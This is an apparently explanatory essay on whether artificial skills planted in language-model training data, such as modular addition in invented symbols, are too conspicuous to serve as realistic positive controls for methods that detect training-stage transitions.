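# Whether Skills Planted in Training Data Are Too Easy to Detect to Serve as Realistic Positive Controls

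## What a planted skill is and what it is meant to check

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. It starts with random internal numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them in many small steps, each based on a batch of tokens (words and fragments of words). During training, the model picks up many abilities, including spelling, grammar, facts and some arithmetic. Researchers want to know when each one appears, partly because an ability that appears after a little extra training is hard to predict from tests of an earlier version of the model. Several groups have built methods that use the record of a training run to detect when something changed. These methods are hard to check because nobody has a list of the changes they should detect. One way to test them is to plant a skill, which means adding an artificial ability to the training data that the model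 could learn from nowhere else, and see whether the method detects it. The value of this test depends on how closely the planted skill resembles ordinary abilities, which is disputed.

### Loss, checkpoints and transitions

At every position in a text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that actually came next. The loss is zero if that probability was 1, about 0.7 if it was 1/2, and about 4.6 if it was 1/100. Training loss is the average of these losses over the training text. It usually falls quickly at the start of training, then slowly and smoothly.

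*How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) defines a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during the run, as the complete set of parameters after a given number of updates. Its checkpoints are at irregular steps (100, 350, 1,250 and so on up to 30,800), close together early in the run and further apart later. Nobody can date a change more precisely than the gap between two checkpoints allows.

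A transition is a fairly abrupt gain in some ability or a fairly abrupt change in internal structure. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, give a formula for placing one. For a measurement f and a window Δ, the break is the step t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)],

which is the point where the curve bends most sharply upward. The formula returns a step for any curve at all, even a nearly straight one, so somebody still has to decide how sharp a bend counts.

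Ordinary training does produce sharp transitions. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) followed Pythia-1B, an openly published model with about a billion parameters, on a test of choosing which of two sentences is grammatical. Accuracy rose from roughly 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing, to above 90 per cent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training, and stayed stable up to 286 billion. Another much-studied natural transition is the formation of induction heads, components that let a model copy patterns from earlier in the same text.

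A stage detector is any method that uses checkpoints or training statistics to identify when a model's abilities or internal structure changed. The crudest looks for a bump in the slope of the loss curve. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, instead estimate the local learning coefficient at each checkpoint, which is low when there are many ways to shift the parameters slightly without raising the loss. They estimate it by sampling parameters near the checkpoint's and measuring how far the loss rises on average. They then place a boundary between two stages wherever the curve of these estimates levels off.

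### Why detectors have no answer key

Hoogland and colleagues applied their method to a small language model of about three million parameters and found five stages. To check whether the stages were meaningful, they looked for matching changes in the model. In the first stage (up to step 900), the model learned which token tends to follow which. In the second it learned common short phrases, and in the third and fourth its induction heads formed. They found no significant change for the fifth stage, but they say their list of changes is not exhaustive.

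The fifth stage could be a false alarm, or it could equally be a real change that none of their measurements covered. The experiment can't show which, nor can it show whether the detector missed other transitions. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into the internal workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the current evidence for this detector as largely retrospective, meaning that researchers find a change in the curve after training and match it to an event they already knew about.

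The loss curve cannot supply the missing list, as simple arithmetic shows. Suppose a model learns five equally common skills, A to E. On text that needs a given skill, the loss falls from 1 to 0 along the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^((t − c)/500)), where t is the training step and c is the midpoint of the fall. The five midpoints are at steps 2,000, 4,000, 6,000, 8,000 and 10,000.

| Step | A | B | C | D | E | Average loss |
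|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 5,000 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 6,000 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 8,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.30 |

Skill C goes from almost absent to almost complete within 4,000 steps. The average falls by 0.10 every thousand steps and stays within 0.005 of a straight line, even at steps between the table's rows. Someone who saw only the last column would have no reason to suspect five separate events and couldn't tell when they happened.

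Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, built a theory on this kind of averaging. They suppose that what a model knows comes in indivisible pieces, or quanta, and that training adds the most useful pieces first. Say the k-th piece helps on a share of the text proportional to k^−(α+1), and learning any piece lowers the loss on its share from b to a. Then after n pieces the average loss is approximately

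L(n) ≈ a + C · n^−α,

with C a constant that depends on a, b and α. Every piece is a jump and the total is a smooth power law. They tried this on an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks of unequal frequency, each of which asks whether a particular set of three bits contains an odd or an even number of ones. On each subtask the loss sat on a plateau and then dropped. The drops came at different times, and the overall loss declined smoothly.

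It is much less certain that natural language works like this. Michaud and colleagues call the assumption that everything a model learns is discrete probably their riskiest. In real language models, they found that the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes instead of one, which could mean that most tokens draw on many quanta, or that there are no quanta. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares the theory with rivals and reports that the theory usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with training steps, which matters because a stage detector depends on timing. However, *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) uses a method called POLCA to split the loss by example and by direction of parameter change, and argues that concealed breakthroughs happen throughout training. A smooth curve is compatible with thousands of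 natural transitions or very few, and Barez and colleagues likewise note, in discussing the crudest detectors, that a flat slope is no evidence that nothing happened.

### Planting a skill

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number. On a clock the fixed number is twelve, so nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock. Suppose a team takes 97 as the fixed number, invents 97 new symbols for the numbers 0 to 96 and another for the operation, and writes out all 97 × 97 = 9,409 sums in that notation. The team keeps some sums back to test whether a model has learned the rule or only memorised the answers. It then trains a language model on ordinary web text and, from step 10,000 onward, mixes in the remaining sums at a rate of, say, one token in every thousand.

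This task is a planted skill. The sums use new symbols because web pages contain plenty of material about clock times and days of the week, which might give a model a head start if the sums used ordinary digits. Since the symbols occur nowhere else, the model cannot have begun learning the task before step 10,000.

The methods for planting a skill are not new, but most of the experiments that bear on planted skills were not designed to test a detector. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023), for example, trained models on mixtures of text and arithmetic to see how performance varied with the proportions. Its purpose was to understand how models learn arithmetic.

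The planted skill serves as a positive control. A laboratory that doubts its virus test will run it on a sample to which it has added the virus. If the test comes back negative, the test is at fault. The laboratory will also run the test on a sample it knows to be clean, the negative control, because a test that always comes back positive would pass the first check. For a stage detector, the positive control is the run with the sums in it. The best negative control is a twin, a second run with the same random seed and the same order of data but without the sums. If the detector reports a change at step 14,000 in both runs, the sums did not cause the report. That report may still be correct, because the twin, unlike a clean sample, goes through all its natural transitions. The twin can therefore show which alarms are unrelated to the sums, but not whether those alarms are false.

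### When the skill begins

A team that plants a skill knows the exposure onset, the step at which the planted data first appears, because it chose that step. It still has to measure the acquisition time, the step at which the model gains the skill. People who recommend planted skills often say that the onset is known, but this is true only of the exposure onset.

Whether a model learns a planted skill, and how quickly, can depend heavily on how much of the training data is devoted to it. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models of 163 million parameters on natural text mixed with artificial sentences stating which of two countries is larger. The sentences were present from the start of training. When they made up 1 per cent of the data, signs of the correct method appeared in the model's answers within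 the first 1,000 steps. At 0.1 per cent this took about 2,500 steps, and before then the model favoured first whichever country it had seen more often, then whichever stood in a particular place in the question. At 0.01 per cent the correct method never appeared, nor did it appear in the control runs, which had no such sentences.

More training does not always make up for a low dose. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed 320,000 invented biographies into web text. When biographies made up a fifth of the data, a model of 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing even after training on each one about 3,000 times. They attribute this to the model's limited capacity, which it gains more by using on the web text until the biographies are common enough to be worth storing. They saw a similar threshold when they planted exercises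 on the slope of a line, a task closer to modular addition. These thresholds are far higher than in the country experiment, so a dose that is enough for one skill may be too low for another. If the dose is too low for the model to acquire the skill at all, the run is really a negative control, and a detector that finds nothing is correct.

Acquisition can also be spread over much of training. In grokking, a model memorises its training examples long before it can handle new ones. The standard example is a model trained only on modular addition, using a small set of sums repeated many times. In the model studied in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026), training loss fell below 0.001 at epoch 476 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Loss on unseen sums began its main decline at epoch 2,390 and had nearly finished falling by epoch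 9,830. Barez and colleagues review internal measurements of such models, which show that the mechanism for the general rule grows gradually during the long plateau after memorisation. They caution that nobody has shown that the quantitative findings carry over to large-scale language training, so the team with the invented symbols has more reason to expect the same order of events than the same numbers.

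The clearest evidence on this ordering outside grokking comes from *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (Naidu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They trained models on ten algorithmic tasks, one task per model and with no repeated examples, in more than 18,000 runs. On six of the tasks, the lowest loss achievable with a given compute budget barely changed over a wide range of budgets, then fell steeply. They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a particular quantity from a model's internal activity. In binary addition, one such quantity is the carry, the 1 that passes to the next column. The probes could read the carries for the early columns before the loss began to fall steeply, and quiet features like these also appeared before the fall within single training runs. The baseline was the same probes applied to models with random weights, which is a negative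 control in the sense above.

A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so Naidu and colleagues also erased features and measured the effect on accuracy. Erasing the carry lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points more than erasing a random direction when the numbers had 16 bits, and by 75 points more at 64 bits. Erasing the other feature they tested in the addition task, the next digit of the first number, made no difference at 16 bits but lowered accuracy by 93 points at 32. Some early features therefore matter a great deal while others may be unused, and a detector that reacts to internal change cannot tell which are which by itself. Naidu and colleagues attribute the delay to the tasks being all-or-nothing. A model with only some of the carries right still gets the output wrong, so partial progress hardly shows in the loss.

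These were isolated tasks, and Naidu and colleagues leave open whether training on natural text has similar quiet periods, though at least one case suggests that it can. Chen and colleagues trained BERT, an older kind of language model that fills in missing words, on books and Wikipedia. Some of its components abruptly began to link each word to its grammatical neighbours, and the model started to get difficult grammar right only after that. When the researchers suppressed this linking, the later improvement in grammar did not occur.

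In the run with the invented symbols, a detector could be scored against three dates. Suppose the sums first appear at step 10,000, useful internal features form around step 12,000, and accuracy on unseen sums climbs at step 15,000. A detector that reports a change at step 12,000 is 2,000 steps late by the first date, on time by the second and 3,000 steps early by the third. A team scoring detectors has to say beforehand which date it is using, and it has to measure the last two. A report at exactly step 10,000 is suspicious, because the model has learned nothing about modular addition by then and the only change is that unfamiliar symbols have appeared in the data.

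The main objection to planted skills is that a block of invented notation, switched on at a chosen step, may stand out so plainly from the rest of training that almost any detector would find it. A detector that passes might still miss every natural transition in the run. A separate worry is that the sums take up training data and capacity that would otherwise go to web text, and so disturb the development the detector is meant to follow. How serious these objections are depends on three disputed points: whether planted and natural abilities emerge in the same way, whether a detector that succeeds on conspicuous signals will also succeed on subtle ones, and whether the planted data changes the rest of the run by more than a different random seed would.

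## The objection: three properties that make planted skills stand out

Nobody seems to have published this objection about stage detectors in particular, but it carries over from neighbouring fields. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) raised it about models that researchers had given one odd belief or habit through extra training on a narrow set of texts. Such models serve as test cases for tools that compare a model before and after training, and the paper concluded that the traces in them are "artificially strong" compared with those of ordinary, varied training. In research on how children acquire language, *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* (2026) made a related complaint about machine-written dialogues. Their vocabulary matched that of real conversation, but they had far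 too little of the fragmentary syntax of speech.

Neither work examines when an ability appears. To turn the worry into an objection about stage detectors, a critic would have to specify which features of a planted skill make it easier to detect, and by how much. Three features of the modular sums from the previous section could plausibly do so. Their symbols are new to the model, the parameter changes they require may have little in common with those for web text, and each sum has exactly one right answer.

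### New symbols

A language model stores a list of numbers, called an input embedding, for each token in its vocabulary and looks it up whenever the token appears in a text. These embeddings form a table with one row per token. Training adjusts each parameter according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. When a token is absent from a batch, changing its row would not alter any prediction, so the gradient on that row is exactly zero.

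In the run with the invented symbols, the rows for those symbols therefore get no gradient until step 10,000, when the sums begin. Anyone who compares these rows across checkpoints can tell which two checkpoints the exposure began between, without testing whether the model can add. The usual optimiser, Adam, makes the change sharper because it divides each parameter's step by the recent typical size of that parameter's gradients. After thousands of zeros, that typical size is zero. With Adam's default settings, the first real gradient then moves the parameter by about 3.2 times the learning rate (the setting that controls step size), almost however small the gradient is. A parameter with steady gradients moves by about one times the learning rate per step.

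Output rows behave differently. A second table turns the model's internal state at a position, a vector h, into probabilities for the next token. If u_v is the row for token v, then

p_v = exp(u_v · h) / Σ_w exp(u_w · h),

and differentiating the loss gives the gradient on that row:

(p_v − y_v) h,

where y_v is 1 if v is the token that actually came next and 0 otherwise. For a token that never appears, y_v is always 0, so every position in every batch pushes its row slightly in the direction −h. The same happens to all unseen tokens, and their rows drift together. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, used this shared direction to find tokens that a model had hardly met in training. When an invented symbol at last occurs as the correct next token, the gradient from that position is (p_v − 1)h instead of p_v h. If training has by then pushed p_v down to one in a million, that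 gradient is about a million times larger than those from earlier positions, and it has the opposite sign.

Some models use a single table for both jobs, an arrangement called tied embeddings. Their unseen rows move at every step because of the output gradients, so there is no exact stillness for the exposure to end. In untied models, the unseen input rows often shrink. Many training recipes include weight decay, which multiplies each parameter by a number slightly below 1 at every step. With learning rate η_t at step t and decay strength λ, an input row that gets no gradient has length

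‖e_T‖ = ‖e_0‖ · (1 − η_1λ)(1 − η_2λ) … (1 − η_Tλ)

after T steps. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, tested this formula on OLMoE-1B-7B, a model with public training data. They took a sample of 364 million tokens from that data. Every token in the sample had an input row with a length between 0.11 and 0.60. The model also had 251 rows with lengths below a millionth, and none of their tokens occurred in the sample. All but one of these rows had lengths between 3.23 and 3.50 trillionths, close to what the formula predicts for the full run. Across 291 published models, they found usable tokens with near-zero rows in 67 of the 190 untied models and in none of the 101 tied ones.

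In a short run the shrinkage is much milder. At OLMoE's peak learning rate of 0.0004 and decay strength of 0.1, a row would lose only a third of its length in 10,000 steps. But the shrinkage would be perfectly regular, so the step where that regularity ended would be easy to find. Some recipes avoid the shrinkage. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on the OLMo 2 models, describes switching off weight decay for embeddings. In an untied model, that would leave an unseen input row unchanged until its token first appeared.

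Land and Bartolo compared several embedding measures with token counts from the training data of an earlier seven-billion-parameter OLMo model. The measures tracked the counts closely over ten orders of magnitude, for both common and rare tokens. The embeddings therefore roughly indicate how often each token appeared in training. A stage detector that monitored all parameters, including the embedding tables, could pass the test with the invented symbols just by detecting that new tokens had appeared. That cue would not help it detect induction heads, which form without any new token entering the data.

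Leaving both tables out of the detector's input removes the most direct form of the cue, but some of it remains because the rest of the network also starts to receive unfamiliar inputs at step 10,000. The cue is also weaker if the tokenizer splits each new symbol into several existing tokens, whose rows already have a training history.

### Directions of their own

The claim about parameter changes needs a short derivation. Let θ stand for all the model's parameters, L_N for its loss on natural text and L_P for its loss on the planted sums. Let g_N and g_P be the two gradients, each a list with one number per parameter. In plain gradient descent, a step on a batch of sums changes the parameters by −η g_P. A small change δ in the parameters alters the natural loss by approximately the dot product g_N · δ, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Substituting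 −η g_P for δ gives

L_N(θ − η g_P) − L_N(θ) ≈ −η g_N · g_P = −η |g_N| |g_P| cos φ,

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. If the dot product is positive, practice on the sums also lowers the loss on web text, and if it is negative, practice raises that loss. If it is near zero, the web-text loss hardly moves.

In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) add up this quantity over training steps to estimate how much one training example helped with one test example. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, they compared the approximation with the actual change in loss at individual steps and found a correlation of 0.978. The approximation leaves out a term that grows with the square of the learning rate, so it is reasonable when steps are small, as *Reciprocity in Machine Learning* (2022) points out.

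By the same formula, a step on the sums lowers the loss on the sums themselves by about η|g_P|². If the two gradients are equally long, the web-text loss falls 40 per cent as much as the loss on the sums when the cosine is 0.4, and 0.4 per cent as much when it is 0.004. The dot product is symmetric, so when it is near zero, training on web text also barely changes the loss on the sums. Steps on the sums then move the model along directions in parameter space that steps on web text barely affect, and a detector that follows movement along one of these directions gets a curve shaped by a single skill.

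Natural abilities are likely to be harder to isolate, because one piece of text can draw on several of them. Kangaslahti and colleagues met a small version of this problem with models that add three-digit numbers, even though arithmetic is an unusually tidy task. When they grouped examples by the shape of their loss curves, they recovered the positions of the digits but not the skill of carrying, which overlaps with other skills. They found carrying only when they also split each example's loss by direction of parameter change.

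Natural training data can also produce near-zero cosines, however. *TFGN* (2026) measured gradient cosines between six kinds of training data in a model of about 398 million parameters. Their absolute values averaged 0.004 for prose and Python code, 0.048 for prose and mathematics, and 0.418 for Python and JavaScript, two programming languages with similar syntax. The model's architecture is meant to stop new training from overwriting old, which may have lowered these figures. On this evidence, the invented sums could be nearly orthogonal to web prose but no more so than Python is. The objection still has some force because the best-known natural transitions, such as those in grammar, occur within prose rather than between kinds of data.

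Raw cosines are also easy to misread. Rao and Rachuri (2026), in *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?*, computed them for a model that both describes and produces images, using one pair of responses at a time. The average between the two tasks was −0.0001. However, the cosine between two gradients from the same task was only 0.040 for describing and 0.006 for producing. A gradient from so little data is mostly noise, and independent noise in millions of dimensions pulls any cosine towards zero. If c_NP is the average cosine between two tasks, and c_NN and c_PP are the averages within each, then

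c_NP / √(c_NN · c_PP)

gives a rough estimate of the cosine with the noise taken out. For the image model this comes to about −0.006, so the two tasks still look orthogonal. But had the raw figure been 0.01, which also looks like nothing, the corrected one would have been about 0.65. A team that reports a raw cosine of 0.01 between its sums and web text has therefore shown very little.

The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, and Garima and colleagues note that the formula changes with other optimisers. Adam rescales each entry of the gradient separately, which can create an overlap where there was none. For example, a model with two parameters might have gradients g_N = (1, 1) and g_P = (1, −1), whose dot product is zero. If recent gradients on the second parameter have been ten times larger than on the first, Adam shrinks the second entry of the step tenfold relative to the first.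 The parameters then change by −η(1, −0.1), up to a constant, and the natural loss falls by 0.9η.

One skill can also affect how quickly another is learned, even when the two are orthogonal. *Physics of Skill Learning* simulates a simplified model with two exactly orthogonal skills, one more common than the other. Under plain gradient descent, neither skill interfered with the other, and the time needed to learn the rarer one was roughly inversely proportional to its frequency. Under an optimiser that uses only the sign of each entry in the combined gradient, the common skill determined nearly all the signs, and the rarer one improved rapidly only after the common one was fully learned. Adam's behaviour was in between. Planted sums could therefore have their own directions and still be learned at a time that depends on what else the model is learning. Whether orthogonality prevents them from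 harming the rest of the run is a separate question.

Indirect evidence suggests that the dot product with web text tends to be small for artificial data. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) reports that mixing synthetic data evenly through training preserved performance on that data without significantly improving the loss on natural language. A dot product near zero could explain this result, but so could a modest benefit that offset the harm of training on less natural text. Only measuring the dot product directly on the planted task would settle the question.

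### One right answer

Much of ordinary text is unpredictable even in principle. Suppose a sentence could continue with any of four equally likely words. A perfect model would give each a probability of 1/4, and its loss would be ln 4, or about 1.39 nats (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). A model with a loss of 1.69 nats on such words can therefore reduce its loss by at most 0.3 nats.

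The answer to a modular sum has no such floor. A model that knows the notation but not the rule can do no better than spread its probability evenly over 97 symbols, for a loss of ln 97, or 4.57 nats. A model that knows the rule can reduce this loss to almost zero. If the team draws the two numbers in each sum at random, however, the model cannot predict them, and the loss on each stays at 4.57 nats until the end of training. A loss curve over all planted tokens would hide much of the drop on the answers, so the team has to measure the answers separately.

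Modular addition also has no easier rule that often gives the right answer. The country comparisons of Chan and colleagues did have one, which was to favour the more familiar country. Countries that the training text mentions more often tend to be larger, with a correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales. In modular addition, each possible answer goes with exactly one second number for any given first number, so seeing only one of the two numbers gives no information about the answer. Symbol frequencies give none either if all the sums are equally common, and memorising individual sums doesn't help with the ones that the team kept back. A model with a rough version of the rule could still improve gradually. For example, if it could narrow the answer down to ten candidates, its loss would be 2.3 nats.

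Shortcuts that partly work complicate how an ability develops. Chan and colleagues found that the preference for frequently mentioned countries faded but never quite disappeared. Late in training, the models were still more accurate when the right answer was the more frequently mentioned country. When planted sentences made up 1 per cent of the tokens, the models skipped the stage of choosing by position in the question and went directly from choosing by frequency to the correct method. When Chan and colleagues evened out how often the text mentioned each country, the frequency stage became weaker and the models learned the task sooner. They saw the same stages in the same order in OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, trained on natural text with no planted sentences, though not every stage appeared for every task and model size. Uniform frequencies and a large share of planted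 sentences are both natural choices for anyone designing a planted skill, but they can weaken or remove stages that ordinary abilities go through.

An experiment on induction heads comes closer to isolating the effect of clean examples. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) tried to speed up the formation of these heads in Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters, by inserting extra training samples. The samples were either natural texts with an unusually strong influence on the heads, such as repetitive XML and LaTeX, or artificial ones generated by programs to reproduce the same patterns. With 12,500 or 25,000 insertions, the artificial samples produced a faster and sharper transition than the natural ones. Chen, Luo and Pan suggest that this is because every artificial sample is "a perfect structural example", while the natural ones contain noise. At 100,000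 insertions the natural samples did better, which they attribute to the limited variety of the artificial patterns.

The model would have acquired this natural ability anyway, so the sharper transition cannot be due to the skill being foreign to ordinary text. The result suggests that a tidy template can sharpen a transition even when the task is not new, although it comes from one small model and the aim was to speed up learning, not to test a detector.

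### How large is the signal?

The three properties suggest that a planted skill produces a strong signal, but whether it does depends on how one adds the signal up. Suppose planted sums make up 0.1 per cent of training tokens and each sum takes five tokens: a number, the operation, another number, an equals sign and the answer. Answers are then 0.02 per cent of all tokens. For comparison, suppose a natural gain lowers the loss by 0.3 nats on 1 per cent of tokens. These figures are illustrative.

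| | Planted sums | Natural gain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all tokens affected | 0.02% | 1% |
| Loss drop per affected token (nats) | 4.57 | 0.3 |
| Drop in overall training loss (nats) | 0.0009 | 0.003 |
| Average squared loss change over all tokens | 0.0042 | 0.0009 |

The overall drop in loss is the share of tokens affected multiplied by the drop on each. The natural gain is more than three times as large as the planted one by this measure, so the planted skill would be *harder* to detect from overall training loss alone. An orthogonal planted skill wouldn't show up at all on a validation set of pure web text. The order reverses for a detector that is sensitive to large changes on a few tokens. If each token's change is squared before averaging, the planted gain is more than four times as large as the natural one, because it is far more concentrated. Whether a planted skill is easy to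 detect therefore depends on what the detector measures.

At these settings, a dose of about 0.33 per cent makes the planted skill affect the overall loss as much as the natural gain does. At higher doses, the planted skill is conspicuous on both counts.

Learning the notation is a separate event from learning to add, and probably a larger one. If the model gives each invented symbol a probability of one in a million when the sums first appear, its loss on each is 13.8 nats. Once it has learned the format, the loss falls to 4.57 nats on each of the two numbers and the answer, and to nearly zero on the operation symbol. The total drop is about 41.5 nats per sum, or 0.008 nats in the overall loss, roughly nine times the effect of learning the rule afterwards. A detector that raises an alarm shortly after step 10,000 may well have found this earlier change, but a team that logs only the alarm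 and the exposure onset could easily count it as detecting modular addition.

### Measuring separability

"Too separable" has no agreed definition, but five measurements could give it one. The tools are familiar, though using them together as a scale for planted skills is only a proposal. Each measurement needs a comparison with naturally learned skills, because a number by itself doesn't show whether a planted skill is unusual.

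Surprisal is the average loss of a reference model on the planted text. The checkpoint from just before the exposure onset is a convenient reference because it was trained on the same web text but none of the sums. The team can then compare the planted text's surprisal with that of ordinary documents. If it is higher than for 99.9 per cent of them, the novelty alone might trigger a detector. Random strings of characters would also score high, so surprisal measures how strange the data is, not whether it contains anything to learn.

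The cosine between the gradients of planted and natural batches measures how far the planted skill has its own gradient directions. Cosines are better than raw dot products here because *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) explains that a few examples with very large gradients can inflate dot products. The team should divide this cosine by the within-task values, as in the correction above, and compare the result with the corrected cosine between, for example, prose and computer code. It should also repeat the measurement at several checkpoints, since gradients change as the model learns.

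Probe accuracy measures how well a probe can tell planted from natural text. With equal numbers of each, 50 per cent is chance. Near-perfect accuracy is expected and doesn't show that planted skills are unrealistic, because a probe could presumably tell Chinese from English just as well. A more informative version looks only at positions where the current token is the same in both kinds of text, such as an equals sign, so the probe can't succeed just by recognising the new symbols.

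The loss drop per affected token is awkward to compare between planted skills and natural gains, because the team knows exactly which tokens are answers for a planted skill but has to work out which tokens benefited from a natural gain. If it picks the tokens whose loss fell most, it will include some whose loss fell by chance and overstate the gain. The team can avoid most of this bias by choosing the kinds of token on one half of the data and measuring the drop on the other half.

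The width of a transition is the number of steps between 10 and 90 per cent of the total drop in loss. It is about 2,200 steps for each of the five skills in the previous section's table, but about 8,000 for their average loss curve, because the skills are learned at different times. A natural ability may look gradual for the same reason, if what researchers treat as one ability is a group of smaller ones learned at different times. Comparing a planted skill's curve on one template with a natural ability's curve on a broad benchmark would therefore exaggerate the difference in sharpness. The gap between checkpoints limits how precisely width can be measured, just as it limits dating.

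A planted skill is too separable for a detector if it lies well outside the range of natural transitions on a quantity the detector uses. The invented sums would very likely be too separable for a detector that uses the embedding tables, but they might be too faint to detect for one that uses only the average training loss.

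## The defence: what an easy positive control can still show

A defender of planted skills can accept most of this objection and still want to run the test. The first use of a positive control is to expose detectors that do not work at all, because of a bug, a badly chosen threshold or a measurement that has little to do with learning. If a detector misses a large change whose date the team has measured, it is unlikely to find a small one. The control can therefore be useful without resembling everything the team hopes to find later.

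A planted skill also makes it easier to tell what caused a detector's alarm. Many things change in a model around the time its induction heads form, and any of them could set off the detector. With the invented symbols, the team can use the twin run to attribute a change to the sums. Nobody can make such a twin for induction heads, because almost all text contains the repeated patterns from which a model learns them. Researchers can suppress a natural ability, as Chen and colleagues did with the grammatical links in BERT, but this interferes with the model itself and may alter other things too.

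### What a pass and a failure are worth

Suppose a team thinks a detector is as likely as not to work on natural transitions, a prior belief of 0.5. It tries an easy control that 98 per cent of working detectors pass. So do 60 per cent of non-working ones, perhaps because they react to any unfamiliar symbol. By Bayes' rule, the team's belief after a pass should be

0.5 × 0.98 / (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.60) = 0.62.

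After a failure, the same calculation with 2 and 40 per cent gives 0.05. The table adds a harder control, such as a fainter skill written in ordinary words. All the pass rates are illustrative.

| | Easy control | Harder control |
|---|---|---|
| Working detectors that pass | 98% | 80% |
| Non-working detectors that pass | 60% | 10% |
| Belief after a pass | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Belief after a failure | 0.05 | 0.18 |

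Easy controls are mainly useful for rejecting detectors, because a failure is almost conclusive evidence that a detector doesn't work, while a pass barely changes the team's mind. Of 100 detectors, half of them working, the easy control would reject 21, only one of which would be a working detector. But 30 of the 79 that passed would not work. The harder control would let through only five non-working detectors, but it would also reject ten working ones.

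Running more easy controls adds limited evidence because their results are unlikely to be independent. A detector that passes once by reacting to new symbols will pass every time. If a team planted five skills in invented notation and the results were independent, five passes would raise its belief to 0.92. In the extreme case, where the first pass guarantees the other four, the belief stays at 0.62.

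The verdict after a failure also depends on assuming that the skill is conspicuous in the quantity the detector uses. The invented sums, for example, may be faint in the overall training loss. If, as a result, only 70 per cent of working detectors passed, a failure would lower the team's belief that the detector works from 0.5 to only 0.43.

The same arithmetic shows why it helps to be certain about the cause. Suppose the harder control is a natural transition, and researchers have identified or dated such transitions wrongly in 30 per cent of cases. In those cases, working and broken detectors alike match the wrong answer only by luck, say 10 per cent of the time. Working detectors would then pass 59 per cent of the time instead of 80, and a failure would leave the belief that a detector works at 0.31 instead of 0.18. A planted skill avoids this problem if the team has measured its acquisition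 time well.

### Synthetic predictions at larger scale

A more ambitious defence is that findings from artificial training data have held up in ordinary training. The best evidence comes from work on network architecture, the way a model's components connect. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.1, trained small models from scratch on five artificial tasks. One task requires the model to follow a chain of links between invented names. Another uses nested arithmetic modulo 23, which is similar to the modular sums.

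The main finding concerned an addition to the network called a Canon layer, which mixes the internal state at each position with those just before it:

h′_t = h_t + w_0 h_t + w_1 h_(t−1) + w_2 h_(t−2) + w_3 h_(t−3).

Here h_t is the list of numbers that represents position t, and the w's are learned weights that multiply it entry by entry. In one version of the chain task, a standard transformer (the usual architecture for language models) had near-zero accuracy at four links, but with Canon layers its accuracy exceeded 50 per cent at eight links.

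This advantage almost vanished when Allen-Zhu trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. The gains were generally smaller than the differences between random seeds. A sceptic could have concluded that Canon layers helped only with artificial puzzles.

Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) tested the predictions with 64 training runs. The models had 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and trained on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of better web text. Sixteen runs compared transformers with and without Canon layers, and the other 48 made the same comparison for three kinds of linear model, which compress the preceding text into a memory of fixed size. The models in each comparison shared the same data, data order and seed, and every configuration ran at two or three learning rates.

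In all four combinations of transformer size and token count, the worst run with Canon layers beat the best run without them on an average of 13 standard tests. At the best learning rates, Canon layers raised the average by 0.8 to 1.5 points. At 8 billion parameters, the model with Canon layers needed about 28 per cent fewer tokens to match the other model's final score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and problem solving. Based on results from the small models, gated linear attention, the simplest of the linear designs, was also expected to catch up with the more elaborate Gated DeltaNet once both had Canon layers. On the 13 tests, Gated DeltaNet's lead of up to 1.1 points shrank to a difference of at most 0.3 points in either direction.

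Another prediction was that Canon layers would help gated linear attention most, Gated DeltaNet less and Mamba2 least. Allen-Zhu counts this order as confirmed at every size, but the evidence is mixed. The training losses support gated linear attention gaining most and Mamba2 least, but on the 13 tests at 3 billion parameters, Mamba2 gained 1.2 points and Gated DeltaNet only 0.5. A further prediction, that linear models learn to follow several links more slowly than transformers, remains untested because nearly every model was close to guessing even on a two-step question.

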